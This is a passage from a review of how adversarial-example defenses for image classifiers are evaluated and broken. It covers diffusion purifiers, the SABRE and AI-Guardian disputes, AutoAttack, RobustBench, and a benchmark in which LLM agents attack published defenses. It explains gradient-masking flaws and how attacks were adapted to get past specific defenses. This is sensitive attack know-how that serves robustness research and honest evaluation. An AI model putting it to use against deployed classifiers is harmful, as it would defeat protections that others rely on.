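Better gradients also changed the ranking of the purifiers. GDMP, which guides the denoising with the original input, scored 75.59% under BPDA, ahead of an older purifier called ADP at 66.91%. Under Lee and Kim's attacks, GDMP fell to 24.06%, below ADP at 33.48%. DISCO, a clean-up method that does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to 0%.

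Designers of later defenses adopted these stronger tests. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) followed Lee and Kim's guideline and reported the highest robust accuracy among the purifiers it compared. *ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and computed the full gradient, recalculating intermediate steps to save memory. It also checked for convergence by increasing the number of iterations and random draws, and found that neither made the attack more successful.

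Other work questioned whether diffusion purifiers remove the attacker's changes at all. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested them against an attacker for whom the process was not random. It concluded that they rely on randomness to avoid the most effective attacks and cannot really purify an image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers rarely restore the original response and more often smooth the changes in a consistent direction. If most of the protection comes from randomness, a test's result depends heavily on how many random draws it allows.

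#### DiffBreak and the counting of random failures

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in every earlier implementation of full gradients it examined. Some attacks averaged over too few random draws. In others, a rounding difference made the forward and backward passes call the diffusion model at slightly different times. None properly handled guidance, a term through which the input also affects the result in purifiers such as GDMP. The gradient through this term requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default.

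MimicDiffusion depends on the input only through guidance, so its designers' attack had almost no useful gradient. This explains the 92.67% accuracy under that attack. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies of each image, and to 2.73% when a single wrong answer among the copies counted as a success for the attacker.

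The difference between those two figures comes entirely from the way of counting. If each purification fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^10,

which is about 65% when p is only 10%. Kassis and colleagues argue that this is the right measure when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, for example to a spam filter. The ten-out-of-ten rule that Athalye and colleagues applied to some randomized defenses is the opposite extreme. A table that mixes the two rules could rank a robust randomized defense below a broken one.

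Better gradients and stricter counting of failures both lowered DiffPure's accuracy under attack. With one purification per image, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% after only ten attack steps, close to Lee and Kim's figure. When a single failure in ten purifications counted as a successful attack, accuracy was 36.91% under an earlier implementation of the full-gradient attack and 17.19% under the corrected one. With a majority vote over ten purifications, accuracy under the corrected attack was 39.45%, so DiffPure kept some robustness to changes within the ℓ∞ limit.

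Kassis and colleagues also proved that a gradient attack through the whole system influences every denoising step, and so steers the diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong. They take this to refute the idea that purifiers return adversarial images to the range of natural ones. The theorem describes what the attack optimizes, so the evidence for how often it succeeds has to come from the measured accuracies.

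#### Attacks also need fair baselines

The same corrections affect claims about attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss on the intermediate images and reported that it outperformed existing attacks on diffusion purifiers by a large margin. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues argued that averaging gradients with EOT is ineffective against these purifiers, and proposed concentrating on vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues reran both attacks with their corrected gradients and compared them with the standard full-gradient attack. Against DiffPure with a majority vote, all three attacks left accuracy between 38% and 40%, so the large margins reported earlier had come partly from weak versions of the standard attack.

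Kassis and colleagues go further and conclude that the additions offer no advantage, but their own results are mixed. When a single failure in ten runs counted against the defense, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the standard attack. They attribute this difference of 18 images out of 256 to random variation, though it is larger than sampling error would usually produce. Against GDMP with a majority vote, DiffHammer did worse than the standard attack, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39% instead of 16.80%. Designers of a new purifier would do well to try both attacks.

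#### Low-frequency attacks and the newest purifier

Another attack by Kassis and colleagues succeeded even against majority voting. It spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels so that random noise hides them less, and it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. However, the attack limits changes by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, instead of by ℓ∞, so it does not refute the claim that DiffPure withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. It does count against the broader claim that DiffPure protects against kinds of attack it was not designed for, which Nie and colleagues had supported with tests on ℓ2 changes and slight spatial distortions.

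*TARO* (2026) introduces a purifier that uses a diffusion model to optimize the image, and tests it against this attack. One-step denoising and a version of DiffPure both fell to 0.0%, while TARO was substantially more robust. The older purifiers' failure serves as a positive control for the attack. TARO also withstood low-frequency adversarial examples that were made against DiffPure and transferred to TARO.

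The test used 20 random draws for EOT, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10. Twenty were enough to defeat the older purifiers, but defeating one with a different procedure may take more. Similarly, BPDA worked well against the purifiers of 2018 but missed most of DiffPure's weakness. A more informative test of TARO would use an attack designed around TARO's own optimization and increase the number of draws until the accuracy stops falling.

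## The SABRE dispute: a broken baseline in a published paper

SABRE (Diallo and Patras, 2024) is another defense that cleans up its input before classification. It filters the input's frequency components to remove the attacker's noise, then reconstructs the input for the classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2024. The paper compared SABRE with ME-Net, a similar earlier defense, without mentioning that Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net in 2020.

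Nicholas Carlini, who had co-written that attack, published a critique of SABRE on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference, and revised it on 27 May and 1 July. The critique includes replies from SABRE's designers, so one party to the dispute is the main source for both sides' arguments. But readers can check several of the disputed points against other papers and the code.

### ME-Net and its break

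*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sets a random share of an image's pixels to zero and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which recovers a table of numbers from incomplete and noisy entries. This method works well when a few underlying patterns account for most of the table. Yang and colleagues found that fewer than five patterns captured 90% of the signal in the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images. They expected the masking to destroy the attacker's noise, which has a finer structure, and the reconstruction to restore the main object.

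The ME-Net paper handled its broken baselines well by listing thermometer encoding and PixelDefend at the corrected accuracies from the 2018 study that broke them. Yang and colleagues also tested ME-Net against 1,000 steps of PGD with BPDA. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ME-Net alone kept 40.8% accuracy and ME-Net with adversarial training kept 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone on the same architecture.

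They designed two more attacks for ME-Net. One computed the perturbation on a reconstructed copy of the image, and the other confined the gradient to the image's main patterns. Both did worse than ordinary BPDA, and the second left the adversarially trained version with 74.7% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that neither attack suited the defense.

The tests did not adequately account for the random mask, which ME-Net draws anew for every image it classifies. Yang and colleagues had repeated their attack from several random starting points, but each step followed the gradient for only one mask. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the BPDA result using models from ME-Net's designers, then averaged the gradient over 40 masks at every step.

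| Attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | ME-Net alone | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: BPDA, 1,000 steps | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Tramèr and colleagues: BPDA, 200 steps | 35% | 50% |
| Tramèr and colleagues: BPDA with EOT, 40 masks | 15% | 32% |
| Croce and Hein: two attacks from AutoAttack, 20 masks | 18.2% | 26.3% |

The rows are not exactly comparable because they cover different variants of ME-Net. Yang and colleagues' figures are for a slow reconstruction method, while Tramèr and colleagues attacked a faster one. Tramèr and colleagues also tried their best attack on the slow method without adversarial training, and it reduced accuracy to 13%. They did not test the slow method with adversarial training because they could not get a trained model and estimated that training one would take about ten years of processor time.

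ME-Net with adversarial training was less robust than the same architecture with adversarial training alone, which keeps over 40% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used in training was too weak, as had happened with other combined defenses. They only partly broke ME-Net without adversarial training, which still did better than an undefended network. When they removed the masking and reconstruction and attacked only the classifier, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier slightly more robust.

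A paper written in 2024 could therefore have listed ME-Net at about 26% with adversarial training and 13% to 15% without it, next to the result for adversarial training alone.

### The complaints about baselines and the replies

Carlini makes three complaints about SABRE's baselines: the paper did not disclose that ME-Net was broken, SABRE's designers did not try the kind of attack that had broken ME-Net, and they reported far too low an accuracy for adversarial training.

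Diallo and Patras answered the complaint about disclosure by saying that they had included ME-Net for benchmarking. But a benchmark is only useful if its score is right, and the ME-Net paper had given corrected scores for its own broken baselines.

Carlini mistakenly dates ME-Net to December 2019. Yang and colleagues put the paper online in May 2019, and it appeared in that year's ICML proceedings, so the February 2020 break came about nine months later, not two. The error does not weaken his complaint, because the break was more than four years old when SABRE appeared at the conference.

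Diallo and Patras replied to the complaint about the untried attack that AutoAttack had already broken ME-Net and that they had run AutoAttack on SABRE too. The first claim is correct. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, tested both versions of ME-Net, a randomized defense, and their attacks roughly halved the claimed accuracies.

However, Croce and Hein ran a modified AutoAttack on ME-Net, using only its two automatic versions of PGD and averaging the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. They left out another of the four attacks because it stops at the boundary between classes, where a small random change can undo its effect. The attack that beat ME-Net was close to Tramèr and colleagues' own, with the same averaging over masks. A standard run of AutoAttack without this averaging would probably be a weaker test of a randomized defense. The SABRE code has a setting for randomness,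 so it matters which form its designers used.

A fault in the code could also have weakened AutoAttack. The first bug Carlini found gave attackers misleading gradients through SABRE's clean-up step, and three of AutoAttack's four attacks rely on gradients. If Diallo and Patras ran AutoAttack through the same code, those three attacks would have had the same problem as PGD. Their reply also makes the failure to disclose harder to defend, because if they knew that AutoAttack had broken ME-Net, they knew that ME-Net's original accuracy was wrong.

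The third complaint is that the SABRE paper reports an accuracy of about 30% for adversarial training on MNIST, where Carlini expects 90% or more. Diallo and Patras replied that they had trained with 7 attack steps instead of 40. This may explain the low figure, but it also means they compared SABRE with a badly trained baseline.

Yang and colleagues used seven steps for CIFAR-10, which is a common choice. For MNIST they followed Madry and colleagues in using 40, and both ME-Net and adversarial training kept over 90% accuracy at a limit of 0.3. The number of steps matters because the limit on MNIST is about ten times the limit on CIFAR-10. With a step size of 0.01, seven steps can move a pixel by only 0.07, while 40 can move it by up to 0.4, enough to reach the MNIST limit from the original image. If SABRE's designers kept that step size, their network trained on much weaker changes than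 it faced in the test. A larger step could have at least partly compensated for this.

Carlini's figure of 90% is slightly high for Madry and colleagues' own network, which kept 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit. But compared with a baseline of 30%, a new defense with 80% accuracy would seem 50 points better when it is actually 8 points worse than well-trained adversarial training.

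### Accuracies that were too high to be true

Some of SABRE's results were impossible whatever the baselines. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points to a graph that gives SABRE over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5. Pixel values on MNIST run from 0 for black to 1 for white. If g is a plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5, then for any image x,

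‖g − x‖∞ = max_i |0.5 − x_i| ≤ 0.5.

An attacker may therefore replace every test image with g. The classifier then receives the same input whichever digit was replaced, so with ten classes of roughly equal size, its accuracy can be only about 10%. A measured accuracy above 60% means that the attack missed a solution that requires no knowledge of the network.

The paper also reported one case where SABRE had 83% accuracy on clean images and 94% under attack. SABRE's designers explained that it removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini answers that an attacker could do better than the attacks in the paper by leaving the images unchanged. Robust accuracy can therefore never be higher than clean accuracy.

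### Successive versions of the defense

Carlini found the first cause of these results in the evaluation code. After he reported it, the designers changed the defense, and he attacked the new version. This continued through the spring of 2024.

| Stage | Change by the designers | Change by Carlini | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | none | removed BPDA from the clean-up step | 0% robust accuracy |
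| Revised code | added rounding of pixel values | applied BPDA to the rounding | 21% attack success on MNIST |
| Correction announced for CIFAR-10 | gave no code or description for six weeks | none | no test possible |
| Code supplied in late May | changed about 300 lines | disabled one line during the attack | 0% robust accuracy |

The first two faults were opposite misuses of BPDA. In the original code, the attack replaced the gradient of the clean-up step with a stand-in, although the real gradient was usable. The stand-in hid information the attacker needed, and Carlini only had to remove it. Rounding has no usable gradient, so an attack on the revised version did need a stand-in for its gradient.

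At first sight, the revised version held up well on MNIST, since the attack failed on almost four images in five. But the result has to be compared with rounding alone. The code that Carlini reproduces sets the number of decimal places to

d = max( min( −⌊log₁₀(1.25 ε)⌋ − 1, 1 ), 0 ),

where ε is the perturbation limit and ⌊…⌋ rounds down. At ε = 0.3, d is 0, so every pixel becomes either 0 or 1. This is binarization, a much older and simpler defense. It works well on MNIST because most pixels are already nearly black or nearly white. An attacker who raises a pixel from 0 to 0.3 achieves nothing, because the pixel rounds back to 0. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can change.

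Carlini compares the 21% attack success rate against SABRE with a reported 13% against binarization alone. These figures suggest that the rest of SABRE made the classifier easier to fool, though they may not come from the same network or attack. SABRE's designers still needed to show that the filtering and reconstruction improved on binarization, and these figures don't support that claim. The designers could have checked it by testing the revised defense with everything except the rounding removed.

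Rounding also offers much less protection on CIFAR-10. At a limit of 8/255, the formula gives d = 1, so the code rounds each colour value to the nearest tenth. An attacker who pushes a value across a boundary such as 0.45 or 0.55 changes the rounded value by 0.1, about three times the permitted perturbation. If colour values were spread evenly, about 63% of them would lie close enough to a boundary for the attacker to push them across. Diallo and Patras told Carlini that the revised version needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10.

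Carlini says he emailed them six times in six weeks for code or a description of that adjustment, then asked the conference's program chairs to help, without success. He then published his attacks. The new code arrived in late May, after the conference, and he broke it as well. Diallo and Patras stayed on the conference program, and Diallo gave the talk.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as the published defense. Diallo and Patras said that their first code release was incomplete, and that the paper omitted the added components because space was limited and they were not fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that a component cannot be both inessential and the only thing preventing a break. His first attack supports his point, since accuracy fell to 0% without the rounding.

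The honeypot defense also changed after Carlini broke it, but the final version of its paper describes both the break and the changes. SABRE's later components were only in the code. Researchers who use SABRE as a baseline therefore need to treat the published method as broken and list any later version separately, with the date of its code.

### Why the reviewers missed it

The same conference had accepted a paper with similar problems the year before. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, reported that their defense reduced the success of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, with a loss of only 0.9% in clean accuracy. AI-Guardian adds a secret trigger to each image and trains the network to give a scrambled label whenever the trigger is present. If M is a mask of ones and zeros and Z a fixed pattern, the image with the trigger is

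t(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · Z.

The network f learns to output P(y) for this image, where y is the true class and P is a secret reordering of the classes. The defense then reverses the reordering to get y. Its designers acknowledged that the trigger must stay secret, but reported that existing techniques could not recover it.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the mask, the reordering and the pattern with attacks written for this defense. The designers' threat model let the attacker inspect f and query the defended model for its class scores. To find the mask on MNIST, Carlini submitted a black image and then 784 images with one pixel lit in each. If lighting a pixel left the scores unchanged, the mask hid that pixel. To find the reordering, he looked for the wrong class that f could most easily be pushed towards from each true class. He then reused the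 earlier queries to find the pattern, adjusting a guess until the scores it produced matched those of the defended model.

All three steps worked perfectly on 100 test models. On the designers' own model, with a limit of 0.25, the attack produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. The designers acknowledged the break. AI-Guardian's secret was fixed, and the 2019 guidelines had warned that an attacker could recover such secrets.

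AI-Guardian's paper contained obvious warning signs too. One graph showed attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace the image with any other. The paper also reported attack success below 15% even when the attacker could overwrite the central 90% of the image, which contains the whole digit in almost every MNIST image.

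In a 2020 essay, Carlini gave three reasons conferences accept broken defenses: good evaluations are difficult, too few reviewers are qualified to judge them, and designers gain nothing by breaking their own work. If someone spends six months on a defense and then defeats it, the result is negative, and conferences rarely publish negative results. Strong attacks also take time to develop, and designers have little reason to develop them if reviewers do not demand them. Carlini does not accuse designers of deliberately running weak tests.

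The difficulty of evaluation could explain the bugs in SABRE's code, since a misplaced stand-in for a gradient is easy to overlook. But it does not explain why reviewers accepted an accuracy of 60% at a limit of 0.5. They could have spotted the error from the graph alone, and Carlini and his co-authors had already published the grey-image argument in two papers. In 2024, Carlini suggested that many people do not realize how hard adversarial robustness is. He argued that reviewers outside theoretical computer science would consult an expert if a paper claimed to solve one of that field's famous open problems, but that they are less suspicious of claims of adversarial robustness.

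Lack of expertise could also plausibly explain why the reviewers missed the broken baseline. A reviewer who did not work on adversarial examples might not have known that ME-Net was broken, and the SABRE paper does not mention it. A search for later work on ME-Net would have turned up the attack. Requiring designers to submit code would be of limited help, because a reviewer would still have to run an attack on it and recognize the faulty gradients. The problem extends beyond security conferences, since the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had all passed review at leading machine-learning conferences.

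Carlini admits he felt bad about criticizing volunteer reviewers in public, and that several people he respects tried to talk him out of it. He also complains that too few researchers check defenses after publication, although hundreds now have the skills. He offers dinner to anyone who breaks the next adversarial-example defense accepted at a top security conference and sends him the attack before he posts his own.

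## Standard attack suites, leaderboards and automated attackers

A reviewer would have needed to know how to attack a defense to find the fault in SABRE's code. Shared tools can partly make up for missing expertise. Anyone can run a standard suite of attacks, a leaderboard can publish results that outsiders have checked, and AI agents may eventually design attacks on their own. How far these tools can replace a case-by-case comparison depends mostly on how unusual the defense is.

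### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could still evaluate their defenses poorly. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a test that works on new defenses without being tuned for each one. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust and runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and check progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

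These two versions use different loss functions. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can round to zero when the network is very confident in the correct class. A designer could multiply all the class scores by 1,000, which changes no decision, and stop the attack almost completely. The other version avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

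Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves this "difference of logits ratio" unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn. On a network by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of the attack and 41.16% under the ratio version.

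FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted label. The last one, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

The table shows how each attack did on the 49 deterministic models in Croce and Hein's study. The last column gives the largest gap on any model between that attack's result and the best attack's.

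| Attack | Models on which it beat the published result | Largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| PGD with the score ratio | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one model, which is the main reason for combining them. Square Attack beat the published result on all nine MNIST models, although it looks weakest in the table.

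AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of 13 of the 49 models by more than ten points, but about half lost roughly four points or less. Croce and Hein also attacked nine randomized models with a version that averages over random draws. Seven of these lost more than ten points, and three lost more than 25. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defenses and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

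### RobustBench

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe a public leaderboard they built around AutoAttack. They run the attacks themselves instead of relying on the results reported by a defense's designers. Designers must have a public paper and share their trained network, though an entry can appear temporarily without the network if it is marked as unverified.

RobustBench accepts only defenses that a standard suite can test reliably. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, because attacks that work without gradients are usually weaker. It must always give the same output for the same input, since randomness makes gradients noisy and complicates the definition of robust accuracy. It also must not run an optimization loop while classifying, because getting gradients through the loop is difficult or takes a lot of computation.

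These rules exclude thermometer encoding, Defense-GAN and the diffusion purifiers. Croce and colleagues concede that this may bias the leaderboard, but they would rather rank some defenses reliably than rank all of them unreliably. They say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear for the excluded kinds of defense. Until then, designers of a new purifier can find a strong adversarially trained baseline on the leaderboard, but they must look elsewhere for other purifiers to compare against.

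Each entry has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known accuracy, which is the lowest measured under any attack. Outsiders can submit the result of a stronger attack through a form in the project's code repository. This applies the rule on corrected numbers, but only to defenses that somebody has made the effort to attack.

Another column marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable because Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing the k-winners-take-all defense combined with adversarial training, which satisfied all three admission rules. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead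 of one lowered accuracy to 7.40%.

Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack had reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a version of the same combination. AutoAttack correctly showed that the defense was much weaker than claimed, and the warning correctly indicated that a stronger attack was possible. But neither tool could provide that attack, and a paper that quoted 18.50% would have overstated the defense's robustness.

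### The leading entries

On 2 April 2026, RobustBench ranked an adversarially trained network from 2024 first on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. It had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. The leader five years earlier had 66.56% robust accuracy.

MeanSparse came second, although its accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, was higher than that of the first-placed network. It takes that network and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. The operation is flat where it removes a variation, so it passes back no gradient there. An attack using BPDA reduced MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

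The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes. A copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from 3 April 2026 lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under BPDA. The network without MeanSparse had 42.66%. Comparing the two networks using AutoAttack alone would have shown a gain of about two points on CIFAR-100 and one and a half on CIFAR-10, but the corrected figures show no gain on either dataset.

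For ordinary adversarially trained networks, other attacks have barely reduced accuracy below what AutoAttack finds. The lowest known accuracy of the 2021 leader was 0.02 points below its AutoAttack result, and that of the current CIFAR-100 leader was 0.01 points below. So AutoAttack seems a good substitute for a custom attack when two defenses differ only in how they were trained, but it is a poorer one when either defense adds a component that affects gradients.

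The right baseline for a new defense may be the best entry with the same architecture rather than the overall leader. The RobustBench README (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) lists architectures as well as accuracies, and its best PreActResNet-18, a small network, has 58.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A new training method that reached 60% with that architecture would be a plausible advance, even though it would trail the overall leader by almost 14 points. The leaderboard also marks entries that use extra training data.

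The leading CIFAR-10 network appeared at a 2024 conference and the leading CIFAR-100 network at one in 2023. Progress may have slowed, or fewer designers may be submitting their networks. An undated copy of the project's code page shows no changes in the previous eleven months, so researchers who want the strongest current baseline should also search for papers missing from the leaderboard.

RobustBench includes some undefended networks, although *VanillaBench* (2026) criticizes it for leaving them out. Its README lists one for CIFAR-10, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, and another for ImageNet. But it lists none for CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ changes, and it does not include an undefended network for each architecture. For example, the leading CIFAR-10 network appears to lose only 1.1 points of clean accuracy, but the undefended network is much smaller. One of equal size might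 score higher and reveal a larger loss.

### RobustML

An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on attacks by outside researchers. It listed their evaluations beside the robustness claimed in each defense paper, which is the comparison researchers need when they look for a broken baseline. Because RobustML did not require a common test, it could cover defenses that RobustBench excludes.

However, if nobody had attacked a defense, RobustML listed only its original claim. In the 2021 revision of their paper, Croce and colleagues wrote that outsiders did not submit evaluations often enough and that RobustML no longer gave a comprehensive overview of the field. The lack of a listed break is therefore very weak evidence that a recent defense is robust. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, so each defense has faced at least one serious attack.

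### Defenses that a standard suite misjudges

RobustBench's admission rules reduce the risk that AutoAttack will fail, but they do not remove it. Defenses with dummy classes appear to satisfy all three rules. These defenses give a network for K classes 2K outputs instead of the usual K, so that each real class has a dummy partner. They train the network to assign an adversarial example to the dummy partner of its true class. At test time, the defense converts each dummy class back into the real one, so a picture of a cat that an attack moves into the dummy cat class is still classified as "cat".

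An attack therefore has to push the scores of both the true class y and its dummy partner y + K below that of some other class:

max(z_y, z_(y+K)) < max_(i ∉ {y, y+K}) z_i.

AutoAttack only tries to push the true class's score, z_y, below at least one other score. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* instead lowers the scores of both the true class and its dummy class, concentrating on whichever is higher at the time. The table shows its results on three kinds of adversarial training with dummy classes added, at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

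| Training method with dummy classes | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-10: DAWA | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency training | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

On CIFAR-10, the defense in the first row looked almost 15 points more robust under AutoAttack than Madry and colleagues' network, which kept 44.04% accuracy, but was almost 15 points less robust under DAWA. The comparison is rough because the two networks have different architectures, but the reversal is too large to ignore. A chart in the DAWA paper gives slightly different figures for this defense, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under DAWA, but they don't change the conclusion.

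The figures in the table come from 1,000 steps of DAWA and 4,900 of AutoAttack, so extra computation does not explain the improvement. On the first defense, DAWA overtook AutoAttack's result after three steps. More restarts of AutoAttack would have kept sending images to the dummy classes. RobustBench's warning might not have helped either, because it depends on Square Attack finding what the gradient attacks missed, and Square Attack used the same wrong objective.

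Spiking neural networks cause a different problem. Their units send all-or-nothing pulses, like nerve cells, instead of continuous numbers, so a pulse's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers train and attack these networks using a surrogate gradient, taken from a smooth function that replaces the jump between no pulse and a pulse, much as in BPDA. If that function is too steep or too flat for the values the network is processing, little or no useful gradient gets through.

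In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attack spiking networks by adjusting the steepness of the surrogate function to the input and using a version of PGD whose step size adapts to imprecise gradients. Their attack succeeded substantially more often than earlier ones across several training methods, architectures and types of neuron. They conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks.

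If a spiking network and a conventional one face the same PGD attack with the same number of steps, the spiking network may appear more robust only because its gradients are worse. The attack on the spiking network needs the better surrogate gradient, even though the conventional network doesn't need one.

### Different versions of the same attack

Researchers may also get different results from supposedly the same attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results of AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench limits every attack to the same number of forward and backward passes. For each network, it combines the best results of all the attacks into a curve of accuracy against perturbation size, then scores each attack by how close it comes to that curve. An attack that matches the curve at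 every size scores 100%.

The self-adjusting PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib software library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute differences like this to details such as the number of restarts and the loss function. They also found implementations that crashed under some conditions or mishandled class labels. Some libraries return the image from the attack's last step even if an earlier step produced a better one.

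If researchers copy a baseline's accuracy from RobustBench but test their own defense with a poor implementation of the same attack, their table will list the same attack for both defenses even though theirs was tested against a much weaker version. They can avoid this by first reproducing the baseline's published result with the attack code they plan to use.

AttackBench scores each attack relative to the best attack in its collection. If every attack misses the same adversarial examples, as standard attacks did with dummy classes, the best of them still scores well. The benchmark therefore helps with choosing an implementation, but a high score does not show that the attack suits a particular defense.

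### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defenses and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the defense. RobustBench is consistent with this conclusion because it restricts which defenses it accepts so that one automatic attack is usually enough. Having a program study an unfamiliar defense and work out how to attack it would be a harder test of their claim.

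Carlini and Tramèr, two of the people who made that claim, later helped create such a test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether agents based on large language models could break published defenses of image classifiers. These agents can read files, write and run code, and use the results to decide what to do next.

To find the defenses, they searched 612,495 papers and used automatic filters to narrow them down to 1,652 that might describe one. They then picked 211 papers that described sufficiently different defenses and linked to code. They could not get most of this code to run after a few hours of work, often because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. Running an earlier defense as a baseline can therefore be hard even when its designers have released the code.

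AutoAdvExBench also includes 24 simplified defenses from a course that teaches people to evaluate robustness. These use real ideas from the literature, but the course's designers rewrote the code to make it short and easy to analyse. Comparing results on these defenses with results on the benchmark's real research defenses shows how much of the difficulty comes from messy research code.

The agent received each defense's code, a way to run it, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images. It could also receive the paper, but this did not help in early experiments. Carlini and colleagues counted a defense as broken if the attack reduced its accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. They led the agent through four tasks: run the network, make it differentiable, attack it with a single gradient step, and extend the attack to many steps.

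| Model | Simplified defenses broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 | 6 or 9 of 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 | 11 of 51 |

The paper gives two different counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the real code. By either count, it did much better on the simplified defenses, and a test that used only those would have ranked it above the newer model. General-purpose coding agents that other researchers designed for different benchmarks broke none of the defenses.

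Many of the failures came mainly from programming problems rather than from attack design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to get 20 of the 51 real defenses into a form it could attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Better programming skills could remove these obstacles without any new insight into defenses.

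The remaining failures are closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not make nine of the defenses differentiable, and for another nine it obtained gradients that did not lead to adversarial examples. In one case, an agent replaced a defense's non-differentiable part with a made-up gradient that was the sum of the input pixels. This supplied a gradient but gave the attack no useful direction. When a defense had misleading gradients, the agents never found the right fix.

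These results support the claim only for the models of early 2025. Both versions of Claude are now old, and ordinary software work caused much of their difficulty, so their success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The results do show that automation is sometimes possible, since the agents together broke 14 different real defenses. But the researchers had already divided the work into steps, and success on the benchmark does not prove that the agent discovered a new kind of attack.

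Researchers have not attacked older and newer defenses equally hard. A capable automated attacker could reduce this gap, because designers could run the same agent with the same budget against both. In the 2025 tests, the models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, far less than a researcher's time. *Claudini*, a paper from March 2026, proposes making an attack search run by AI agents a minimum requirement for new defenses.

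Even with equal budgets, an agent may attack the older defense more effectively, because its training data may include a description of the attack that broke that defense, and no such attack exists yet for the new one. Carlini and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem in 2025, because even giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not make it much more successful. A better agent could make more use of such information, and the comparison would again favour the new defense.

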